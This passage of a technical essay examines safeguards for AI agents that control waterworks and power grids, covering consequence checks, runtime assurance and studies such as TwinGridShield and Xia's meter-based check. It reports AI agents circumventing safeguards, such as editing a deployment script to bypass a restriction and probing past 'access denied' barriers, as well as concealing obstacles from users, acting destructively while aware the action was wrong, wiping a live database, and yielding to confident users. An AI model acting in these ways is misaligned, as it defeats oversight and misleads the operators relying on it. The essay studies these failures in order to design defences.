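Organisations seem to rely more on approval than on recovery. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. Nineteen had agents in live use, and none of the 19 let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. Only four of the 25 had tested their response to an AI incident, and 11 admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done. The sample is very small, but the problem is real because restoring an agent to an earlier state does not reverse the changes it has already made to records and transactions.

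Physical effects limit undo more firmly. If the operator cancels the order for 15 mg/L after ten minutes, the chlorine level in the full storage tank will have risen only to about 1.8 mg/L, and no harm is done. If she waits 98 minutes, changing the setpoint back won't remove the chlorine from the tank, and nobody can recall the water that has already reached people's taps. She has more time if the tank is larger, and almost none if the plant pumps straight into the mains.

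If an agent closes a breaker while a repair crew is touching the power line, opening it again a second later may not save them. The command to close the breaker therefore needs an interlock, and approval from someone who has spoken to the crew.

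## Checking what a command would do

The warning about the storage tank helps only if the operator reads it. The software that produced the warning could also have refused the command. A consequence check predicts what a command would do and blocks it if the result would break a limit, even if an authorised person has confirmed the command. The prediction can be as simple as comparing two numbers or as complex as simulating a power grid.

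### From format to simulation

A format check confirms that a command has all its parts, such as a pump that exists, a number and a unit. The order for 15 mg/L of chlorine passes because it is well formed.

A range check compares the number with fixed limits. At the waterworks these are 0.5 and 3 mg/L, so 15 fails. The designer must also decide what the software does with a value that fails. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes control software that "clamps" such a value, replacing it with the nearest one allowed. Clamping would turn 15 into 3, which is twice what the operator wanted, and she might never find out. Clamping suits signals that change many times a second, but when a person has typed the order, the software should refuse it and display the reason.

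A rate check limits how far or how fast a value can move. If one order can change the setpoint by at most 0.2 mg/L, the check blocks the jump from 1.5 to 15 even when an engineer has widened the range to 25 and forgotten about it. It also blocks 2.5 typed for 1.5, which the range check allows. But an AI agent might respond to a refusal by splitting the change into 68 small orders and sending them all within a minute. A limit of 0.2 mg/L per hour prevents this, since the setpoint would then take 12.5 hours to rise from 1.5 to 4. However, an operator who needs 2.5 mg/L after a storm would have to wait five hours.

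Amazon added both kinds of limit after a typing error. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an employee investigating a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service, ran a command on the morning of 28 February 2017 to remove a few servers and got one of the inputs wrong. The command removed many more, including servers for the subsystem that tracks every stored object in the region and the one that allocates space for new objects. Both subsystems needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal, and for the first two the company couldn't update its service status page properly because the page's controls depended on S3.

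The employee was authorised and was following an established procedure, so neither access control nor more training would obviously have helped. AWS blamed a tool that "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". AWS made the tool remove capacity more slowly and blocked any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

The minimum-capacity rule does more than a fixed range check because it depends on the system's current state. If a subsystem needs 800 servers, removing 100 is fine when 1,000 are running but dangerous when 850 are.

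A state-dependent check often also has to look ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Its inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, to limit wear, must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The software forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A tank at 94 litres is still safe, but opening the valve could add 6 litres before anyone could close it again, filling the tank. Hobbs and colleagues give the similar example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

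The most thorough check is a simulation, which calculates a command's result from the system's present state. Suppose the operator asks the assistant to close the plant's inlet for five hours while a contractor cleans a filter. A full tank can supply the town for eight hours, but a half-full one would run dry after four. To check this order, the simulation only has to divide the amount of water in the tank by the rate at which the town uses it. The calculation is harder for a power grid, because opening one line pushes power onto others.

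### Simple checks on complex controllers

Engineers worked out the general design well before language models controlled equipment. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a surgical patient who can press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify that the patient will behave correctly, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Infrastructure controlled by a hurried operator or a language model poses much the same problem.

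Sha explains the solution with two programs that sort lists. One is fast but too complicated to verify, while the other is slow but proven correct. The computer runs the fast program, allowing it to rearrange items but not to change, add or delete any. The computer then goes through the output once to check whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the computer uses the slow one. The result is always correct and usually quick, because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

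The Simplex architecture is the version for machines. A complex controller runs the machine, and a simple, trusted controller takes over when a monitor detects trouble. The monitor only has to establish that a command would keep the machine in a condition from which the simple controller can recover. It often can't determine whether the command is the best one, or even correct. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated flight-control software should stay within the limits that a second controller, which uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, can handle.

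Hobbs and colleagues call the whole family of such designs "runtime assurance". They point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when the complex controller changes, for example when a supplier replaces the assistant's language model. They also warn that engineers who use runtime assurance still need some confidence in the complex controller.

The unverified controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. The aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system predicted that the jet would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

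Shielding applies the idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the "shield" in advance from a precise statement of the safety rules and a rough model of the environment. It can sit in front of the learner and offer only safe actions, or behind it and replace an unsafe action with a safe one. A waterworks could do both, telling the assistant the permitted range before it chooses and checking the command afterwards. If an operator typed the unsafe order, though, refusing it is again better than silently replacing it.

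The later paper *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as intervening only when a violation would surely follow. The hot-water shield is stricter and intervenes whenever a violation is possible. When the tank holds 94 litres, for example, the shield keeps the valve closed because the tank could overflow, even though someone might be drawing enough water to prevent it. Infrastructure generally needs the stricter rule, at least where refusing a command does little harm.

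*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a similar loop built around language models for industrial plants. A model proposes an action, a digital twin simulates it, and a validator compares the outcome with the limits. If the action fails this check, the model receives the reasons and tries again. After a set number of failures, the system hands control to a cautious fallback or a person.

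Part of this was tested on a laboratory rig with two small heaters, where the model had to hold an average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. In simulation, the best language model had an average error of about 0.6 degrees, compared with 0.2 for a conventional controller. The models also made basic physics mistakes. One ignored heat loss, and the predicted temperature was 3.3 degrees too high at the end of a 30-second comparison. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Newer ones would probably do better, but a simulator is still better for the calculation because engineers can test it thoroughly.

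In the heater experiment, when the model ran out of attempts, the software applied the best action found so far, even though the general design calls for a fallback. If no proposal passes the check, the software should instead refuse the command. The model also took 34 seconds on average to settle on an action for the real heaters, against 12 in simulation, largely because the heaters kept running and the readings changed while it revised its proposals. The software should therefore repeat the check just before the command takes effect.

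### TwinGridShield

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, a paper from August 2026, applies a consequence check to AI agents that give orders on a power grid. The agent can propose only four kinds of action, which are changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting some customers' load, and doing nothing. It has no login for the equipment. Every proposal goes to a separate program, which releases it according to this rule:

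G(x, a) = [a is well formed] × [f(x, a) is in S]

In this formula, x is the present state of the grid, a is the proposed action, and f(x, a) is the state that a simulation predicts. S is the set of safe states, in which all parts of the network are still connected, no line exceeds its rating, every generator is within its limits, and no more customers have lost power than the rules allow. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so G is 1 only when both statements are true. If G is 0, the action is not carried out, and a person or a separately certified controller receives a list of the broken limits.

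A grid with three stations shows why the second bracket matters. A power station at A sends 90 MW to a town at B. A direct line from A to B can carry 100 MW. A second route runs through a switching station at C, over two lines that can each carry 50 MW.

To calculate how the power divides, Rafy uses the "DC" approximation, which ignores voltage problems and treats the flow on a line as proportional to the difference in phase angle between its ends. The phase angle is how far the alternating voltage at one station runs ahead of the voltage at another. Suppose each line carries 10 MW per degree. Power in must equal power out at C, so C's angle is halfway between those of A and B. If B is at 0 degrees, A must be at 6 and C at 3, because 10 × 6 + 10 × 3 = 90.

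| Order | Direct line A–B (limit 100 MW) | Route through C (limit 50 MW) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 MW | 30 MW | |
| Open line A–C | 90 MW | 0 MW | Release |
| Open line A–B | 0 MW | 90 MW | Refuse |

With line A–B open, A's angle has to rise to 18 degrees to push all 90 MW through C, and both lines on that route carry almost twice their limit. The orders to open A–B and A–C differ by one letter, and both have the correct format. An operator who typed A–B when she meant to take A–C out for repair would learn of her mistake when the system refused the order.

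At night, when the town needs only 45 MW, either order would pass the simulation. The check would no longer catch her slip, because it tests whether the result is safe, not whether she intended it. The repair crew at A–C could still be working on a live line, so they also need hardware interlocks and padlocks.

Rafy proves that no released command can lead outside the safe set, as long as three assumptions hold:

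1. Every command to the equipment goes through the check.
2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the check releases.
3. The simulation predicts exactly every quantity that the safety limits use.

Designers can make the first two assumptions true with access control, for example by giving only the checking program a login. They would no longer hold if an agent found an engineer's saved password. The third assumption is never quite true of a real grid.

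The tests used a standard model network with 14 stations, 20 lines and five generators. A random source, rather than a language model, proposed the actions. It was set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time in trials that represented an attack and 6% of the time in ordinary ones. In 500 attack trials it produced 421 unsafe proposals. A format check released all 421, and a filter that looked for suspicious wording released 210. TwinGridShield released none of them, while still releasing every safe proposal.

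The ordinary trials are closer to what a careless operator would do in routine work. The published totals imply that these trials contained 40 unsafe proposals, and TwinGridShield blocked those too. It made 95% of its decisions in less than half a millisecond, though on a very small network.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the same simulation decided which actions counted as unsafe. It shows that the program follows its own rule. Rafy says so plainly and treats a second experiment as the main result, in which the checking program kept its original data while the "real" grid differed from it. These are the shares of truly unsafe actions that it accepted:

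| Size of the error | Each load differs at random from its measurement, by up to this much | Every line's real rating is lower than recorded, by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong ratings do more damage because they all err in the same direction, while random errors in the loads partly cancel out. In the three-station example, suppose the lines through C can carry only 40 MW because someone downgraded them after a fire and never updated the file. At night the simulation would release the order to open A–B, and both lines would carry 45 MW, about 12% too much. A careless entry in a spreadsheet can weaken the check for every later order, including those from careful operators.

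Designers could add a margin, such as limiting each line to 80% of its recorded rating, but the check would then refuse some safe orders. Even with perfect records, the approximation leaves out voltage, failures that spread from line to line, and sequences of orders that are harmful only in combination.

### When the checker shares the agent's data

In the example of the outdated file, the agent and the simulation would both have read the wrong rating and treated the line as strong enough, so the agent would have proposed the order and the simulation would have confirmed it. Their agreement would not be a second opinion, though it would look like one, because both relied on the same file. The file is a common cause, like the dirty chlorine sensor that gave a wrong reading to both the controller and its trip.

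*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026) tests ways to address this problem in a local power network with many solar plants. Solar output raises the voltage nearby, so the operator caps how much power each plant may export. A request to relax a cap is safe if the voltage would stay within 5% of its nominal value throughout the network. The ordinary check estimates the present voltages from the same data and records the agent uses, adds the rise a simulation predicts, and compares the total with the limit. It also runs statistical tests for faulty data.

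Xia's version adds readings from four customers' smart meters, which reach the operator by a separate route, and uses the measured voltage in place of the estimate:

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 105%

Suppose the estimate at one house is 102.8% and the predicted rise is 1.2 points. The ordinary check adds them to get 104% and approves the request. If the meter shows 104.1%, the new check gets 105.3% and refuses. The new check reads only the meters where the predicted rise is greatest, because that is where the request could do harm.

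The predicted rise could also be wrong, so the check then makes only a quarter or half of the change, reads the meters again and compares the measured rise with the prediction. If they differ too much, it blocks the rest of the change and passes the request to a person.

Xia compared the checks on 1,654 simulated requests, all close to the limit. When an attacker falsified the solar plants' data, the ordinary check approved 95% of unsafe requests, while the version with independent readings approved 3.1%. Attacks tailored to that version raised its rate to 20%.

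The extra readings help most when the check lets them overrule bad data instead of averaging the two. When Xia fed the same four readings into the voltage estimate, the false data largely outweighed them. With both methods tuned to refuse about the same number of safe requests, the estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct comparison approved 8%.

The protection has a price. With no false data at all, the new check refused 22% of safe requests, against 3% for the ordinary one. More meters made it safer but also more obstructive:

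| Meters read | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 37% |

A simple safety margin would have refused more safe requests than the new check did. Lowering the voltage limit by half a percentage point made the ordinary check refuse 51% of safe requests, and it still approved 71% of unsafe ones under attack. All the safe requests tested were within 1% of the limit, and the new check almost never refuses requests further away. If one request in 20 is within 1% of the limit, the new check would wrongly refuse only about 1% of all safe requests.

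### Errors in the records

Careless staff are more likely to leave errors in a record than to falsify data, and Xia tested six ordinary errors of this kind. The percentages below show the share of unsafe requests that each check approved.

| What the records got wrong | Ordinary check | With meters and a trial step |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the three phases (live conductors) a solar plant is connected to | 42% | 12% |
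| The impedance of a side line, which was really 60% higher | 24% | 10% |
| A voltage regulator's position, off by one step | 14% | 1% |
| Whether a solar plant's automatic voltage control is on | 12% | 3% |
| Whether a capacitor bank, which raises the voltage, is on | 0% | 0% |
| Which supply a section of the network is connected to | 0% | 0% |

A hurried repair could cause any of these. An electrician might reconnect a solar plant to a different conductor without telling the office, or a technician might turn off a plant's voltage control for a test and forget to turn it back on.

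The largest errors were the least dangerous. Recording the wrong supply made the data so inconsistent that the statistical tests detected the error every time. The ordinary check then also rejected every safe request until someone corrected the record. This disruption is a nuisance, but it prompts the correction. A single wrong phase label causes no such disruption, so it can stay in the files for years.

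Wrong phase labels were also the hardest error for the new check to catch. Although the meter readings are independent, the list matching meters to conductors comes from the same records as the wrong labels. Using the meters alone reduced unsafe approvals only to 28%, and adding the trial step reduced them to 12%. Most of the remaining failures happened when the check could try only a quarter of the change, so the voltage difference was hard to distinguish from noise.

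For the waterworks, this suggests comparing the plant's chlorine sensor with a hand-held test before a large change, then making a small part of the change and testing again. If an increase of 0.1 mg/L entered on the screen raises the sample's chlorine by 0.3 mg/L, someone has probably entered the wrong pump model or chlorine strength. But if swapped labels lead the operator to sample from the wrong tap, the hand-held test is no more reliable than the sensor.

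### Trials with Claude models

Xia also put three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in the role of the agent. They could estimate voltages, read meters and carry out a trial step. They were not required to do any of these, but they read meters in 89% to 100% of cases. When the solar data was falsified, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the voltage limit, whereas a simple script that relied on the estimate broke it every time.

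A note saying that verification wasn't required weakened this caution in two of the three models. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all in the wrong place, and Opus approved none. The note was part of a simulated attack, but a busy colleague could write the same thing. When phase labels were wrong, Haiku broke the limit on four of 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet on one and Opus on none. With written instructions for checking, the counts were one, four and two, differences that could be due to chance. When Xia applied the independent check to the decisions made without those instructions, one violation remained among 69 unsafe requests with wrong labels, and none among 261 with falsified data.

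In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could choose whether to call the check. Haiku called it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory did not reduce their violations, nearly all of which came from errors the check had missed. The trial also included a script that never called the check. The script caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory, although none of its requests were carried out in the compulsory case. A compulsory check therefore helps mainly with careless agents, and whoever installs it can't be sure whether the agent in use next year will be careful.

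Without any check, the models also carried out only 68% to 76% of the safe increases that plants had requested, compared with 96% for the trusting script behind the independent check. A reliable check may therefore make it possible to use an agent that grants requests more readily.

### The bug in Facebook's audit tool

A consequence check is software and can itself fail. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity on the backbone network linking Facebook's data centres disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that its systems audit such commands to prevent mistakes like this, but that a bug in the audit tool kept it from stopping this one. The company had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM later asked for details, so outsiders still don't know what the command or the bug was.

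A second automatic rule made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer the queries that turn its web names into numerical addresses. Each site stops advertising itself to the internet if it can't reach the data centres, on the reasonable assumption that its own connection is faulty. This time all the sites lost contact and withdrew at once, so nobody could find Facebook's servers. A rule preventing the last few sites from withdrawing, similar to Amazon's minimum capacity rule, might have kept the names working, though the data centres would still have been out of reach.

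The loss of the network also disabled many of the tools Facebook would have used to investigate. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them. Facebook had practised for large failures, which helped it restart without further crashes, but it had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

The audit tool seems to have been the last safeguard against a single command disrupting the whole network. Rolling the command out in stages, starting with one region, would have limited the damage however badly the tool failed. Such a tool also needs regular tests, as the overfill switch at Buncefield did, and these should use commands that the tool ought to refuse.

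### Incomplete models, false refusals and bad limits

A check can enforce only the limits written into it. The waterworks' tank calculation includes chlorine and volume but not, say, a burst pipe draining the tank twice as fast as usual. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that real systems deviate from their models and that a large deviation invalidates the guarantee. As a partial remedy, they describe predicting a range of outcomes and refusing the command if any of them breaks a limit. For the inlet, the software might assume that the town will use up to 50% more water than usual. The five-hour job would then need 375,000 of the tank's 400,000 litres, so the check would allow it only when the tank was nearly full. A range doesn't help with a danger that nobody thought to include, so the plant still needs its physical trips.

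Wrongful refusals can be as harmful as missed dangers if they lead people to switch the check off. While engineers were developing the F-16's system for avoiding collisions with the ground, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The engineers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these tests, they concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers.

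Infrastructure designers could borrow this method by testing a proposed limit against the past year's orders to see how often it would have blocked operators. At the waterworks, where the setting has stayed between 1.2 and 2.0 mg/L, a limit of 3 mg/L would have blocked no orders, while a limit of 1.9 would have blocked several harmless ones and annoyed the operator.

The hardest objection is that the people who set the limits can be as careless as those who give the orders. They can, but they set limits much less often. If engineers change the chlorine range four times a year and get one change in 50 wrong, they will make such an error about once every 12 years. But a bad limit stays in force until someone notices, and before then an operator who sends 50 orders a day may well send one that the limit should have blocked.

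The range that an engineer sets for the controller therefore needs limits too. The controller could refuse any range that goes above 5 mg/L, the top of the sensor's scale, which would stop an engineer from entering 35 instead of 3.5. This would also block the upper limit of 25 mg/L that he needs to disinfect a pipe, so disinfection should have a separate mode that closes the outlet to the town. Every night, a small program could also send an order for 15 mg/L to a copy of the controller with the current settings, and alert the engineer if the copy accepts it.

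## How AI models respond to careless orders

An AI model reads the order for 15 mg/L and turns it into a command before any limit or simulation is applied. The model is the only safeguard that works from the operator's own words, and current models can recognise 15 mg/L as an absurd level for drinking water. If they stopped such orders reliably, some later checks would hardly matter. Tests suggest that models became much more careful during 2026, but the improvement has been uneven.

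### Comply, ask, warn or refuse

A model can comply with an order, carry it out with a warning, ask a question and wait for the answer, or refuse.

| Response | Chlorine | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | "Set residual chlorine to 1.6" | "Clear that alarm", when one alarm is sounding and its cause has gone |
| Ask | "Put the chlorine back to normal", the day after an engineer changed the usual target | "Clear that alarm", when two alarms are sounding |
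| Warn | "Set residual chlorine to 2.5", which is within the limits but above anything in the past year | "Clear that alarm", when its cause is still present |
| Refuse | "Set residual chlorine to 15" | "Turn that alarm off for good" |

When the model refuses to set the level to 15, it should also ask the operator what level she wants. She can agree to the friendlier "Did you mean 1.5?" without thinking, whereas an open question makes her supply the number again. If she insists that 15 is normal, the model should still refuse, and it can point to the plant's own records.

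A warning alone is enough only when there is time to reverse the order. An increase to 2.5 mg/L takes hours to spread through a full storage tank, so the assistant can make the change at once and mention that the setting is unusual. If an order would cut off a street's water, the assistant should ask the operator to confirm it first.

"Clear that alarm" could mean silencing the sound, recording that someone has seen the alarm, or disabling it. A sensible assistant picks the mildest reading. It silences the sound, leaves the alarm working, and tells the operator what it has done, so an operator who wanted more loses only a few seconds.

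Questions also have a cost, because people stop reading them when there are too many. Asking is worthwhile when

p × H > c

where p is the chance that the model has misread the order, H is the harm if it has, and c is the cost of the question. Suppose an operator types "stop it" while two pumps are running. If the model has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong one, and that would waste an hour, the expected loss is six minutes, and a 30-second question is cheap. For an increase of 0.1 mg/L that someone can reverse in two minutes, a 1% chance of error costs about a second, so the model should just comply. The weak point is p, because a model that has misread an order may be quite sure that it hasn't. An engineer can at least set H in advance for every command on the assistant's list.

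### Tests in which nobody means harm

Most safety tests of AI models involve a malicious user or a hidden attack. ToolEmu (2023) began a line of tests in which the user means well and the agent does damage by accident. It used one language model to imitate the tools that another was using.

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents ask for missing information. They had a language model remove important details from 500 real reports of software problems. A simulated user with the full report could answer the agents' questions. The agents ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and the researchers checked each repair with the software's own tests. Asking questions raised performance by up to 74% compared with working from the short report alone. But the models had trouble telling complete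 reports from incomplete ones, and they seldom asked questions unless their instructions encouraged it. The study measured failed repairs rather than damage, but it suggests that an operator who leaves something out can't rely on the assistant to notice, although the assistant will probably make good use of her answer if it does ask.

*Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness* (Shayegani et al., 2025) tests situations closer to accidental harm. Its 90 tasks, set on a simulated desktop computer, include requests that look harmless but are dangerous in context, requests that lack an important detail, and requests that are contradictory or impossible. An AI judge assessed whether the agent went ahead anyway, and agreed with human reviewers about 94% of the time. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, went ahead in 80.8% of cases on average. Telling them to be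 careful helped, but substantial risk remained. The agents tended to work out how to carry out a request without considering whether they should, and sometimes justified an action by saying that the user had asked for it.

At a waterworks, the equivalent of the contradictory tasks would be the order "Turn off the dosing pump until Monday and keep the chlorine at 1.5". The assistant should reply that it can't do both. An agent of the kind Shayegani and colleagues describe might switch off the pump because that half of the order is easy.

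The researchers chose tasks that were likely to cause agents to make mistakes, so 80.8% is not a rate to expect in ordinary work. The models they tested are also more than a year old.

### OpenAI's workplace tests

Newer figures come from system cards, the reports AI companies publish about the testing of each new model. The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) published in September, describes tests in realistic email, messaging, project management and sales software. The tasks combine ambiguous instructions with similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and each can be completed safely. OpenAI counted how often the model caused an outcome it shouldn't have, without and then with a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol is the older model.

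| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

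The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate, so written instructions can work better than they did at PocketOS, where the agent ignored its rules against destructive actions. The policy made much less difference to Astra, which was already more careful. The page *GPT‑6 Astra*, which OpenAI aims at business customers, reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on OpenAI's internal benchmark of difficult business scenarios. OpenAI designed the benchmark and uses the result to sell Astra, so an outside test would be more convincing.

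The zero rates of destructive actions are encouraging, but none of these tasks involved a pump or a breaker. OpenAI cautions, about a related set of tests, that the absence of failures doesn't establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

In one of those related tests, which is more worrying for infrastructure, the model meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, and should stop. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off other controls that would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts. But a waterworks assistant that behaved the same way might respond to a rejected setpoint by trying to raise the pump's speed directly. The plant therefore has to limit every command that can raise the chlorine, including ones that operators never use.

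OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's work with Codex, its coding agent, while another model simulated the tools. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI calls the prevalence very low, which is true for office work. At a site with 18,250 orders a year, Astra's rate would mean 11 or 12 serious incidents annually. Nobody has measured the real number, but it should be smaller because an order to a waterworks gives an agent much less room to overreach than a programming task does.

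In one flagged run, a user in a hurry asked Astra, an AI agent, to deploy emergency changes straight from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed deployments to the live system only from the main version of the code. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception, then tried to deploy.

According to OpenAI, misbehaviour in coding generally comes from eagerness to finish the task and from treating whatever the user hasn't clearly prohibited as allowed. The second tendency is the reverse of a fail-safe default. Explicit limits help. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

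In the same exercises, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A waterworks assistant that texts a question to an operator who is driving might get the automatic reply "I'm on the road and will reply later". The control software has to check whether a reply is an actual answer, because a model may mistake other messages for one.

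### Obstacles that go unreported

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce them, but a company that connects the model to a waterworks would have to write and test its own instructions.

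An omission of this kind may be worse than an open failure when the operator can't check the work. Suppose an operator asks the assistant to flush the north main and check that the chlorine at the far end has recovered. The assistant flushes the main, but the sensor at the far end is offline, so it reads the one at the plant instead and replies, "Done, chlorine is normal." If it had mentioned the offline sensor, she would have driven out with a test kit. An untrained operator has no reason to ask where the reading came from, though an experienced one might.

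A better prompt will not solve this completely. The control software should attach its own list to every report, showing which commands ran, which the equipment refused, and where and when each reading was taken. The model can explain the list but should not be able to edit it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is more pessimistic about the results. He expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenges to grow harder, so he thinks similar scores mean developers are falling behind. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. This makes a good test score weaker evidence of good behaviour at a real plant, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse when it isn't being tested.

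### A live database used as scratch space

In July 2026, a developer let Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, work directly on a website's live database while it reworked some of the site's pages. The agent could run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The developer described the result on Reddit, and Antipov (2026) retells the account for the Russian news site SecurityLab in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

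The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. For this, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma wiped all 22 tables, including the users and reviews, and began rebuilding them from outdated instructions. Two tables were not recreated because the instructions didn't include them.

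Neither the developer nor the agent had set out to delete anything. The command was "migrate diff", and "diff" is short for "difference", so the name suggests that it only compares things. A filter for words such as "delete" would have let it through, and a person skimming an approval prompt might well have done so too.

The agent stopped within minutes, told the developer that the database was gone and accepted the blame. The GPT-6.2 models sometimes failed to report honestly, but this agent did, which let the recovery start early. Most of the data was restored from backups and other sources. It was a personal project, so little was at stake.

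A waterworks can create the same risk by giving its training simulator and its real controller nearly identical addresses. An assistant asked to "try out" a flushing sequence could then open real valves. Keeping the simulator on a network with no connection to the plant, and giving the assistant that uses it no login for the real controller, would help more than telling the assistant to be careful. The assistant could still pick the wrong address, but the command would fail.

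### Can the model's judgement be trusted?

The best argument for relying on the model is that it can catch errors no engineer wrote a rule for. Suppose an operator asks the model to close valve 12 for an hour. The valve exists, she has the right to close it, and a simulation shows that pressure elsewhere will hold. But according to a note in last month's work orders, valve 12 supplies a dialysis clinic, which can't treat patients without water. A model that reads the note can ask whether anyone has told the clinic. Fixed rules would give the same protection only if an engineer had anticipated the problem and marked the valve.

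A model can also work out what people mean from a conversation, which makes it more useful than a form that rejects anything incomplete. How well models do this is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles greatly to work out what the user wanted, and that "mission creep" is common. He is a persistent critic of OpenAI's safety record, and this is his impression rather than a measurement, but it shows that skill at hard problems doesn't guarantee good judgement about ordinary requests.

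Knowing that an action is wrong doesn't always stop a model from taking it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analyses of its internal workings indicated that it knew at the time that it was doing something it shouldn't. More chemistry training data would not fix this.

A model's caution can also change with an update. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though the rates were low. GPT-6 Astra did so less often than GPT-5.6 and was much better at reporting that a search tool was broken. GPT-6.2 then became worse at mentioning obstacles. A plant whose supplier installed each new version would have gone through all these changes within a year.

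The plant can partly protect itself by keeping a file of careless orders and running them all on a simulator before it accepts an update. The file should include the 15, the vague alarm order and any other order that has caused trouble before. Each should be run many times, because the same order can produce different responses. Even 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 1%.

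Models may also give way to a confident user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. Newer models are probably firmer, but in Xia's grid trials a note that verification wasn't required still made two of the three Claude models less cautious. Operators are often confident when they are wrong, so a model that yields to confidence fails to correct them when they most need it.

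The model can also make the same errors as the operator because both read the same records. A wrong label in the plant's files is then a common cause of both errors, like the outdated line rating in the grid example. A model that is good at catching typing errors may still miss every bad order that comes from the label.

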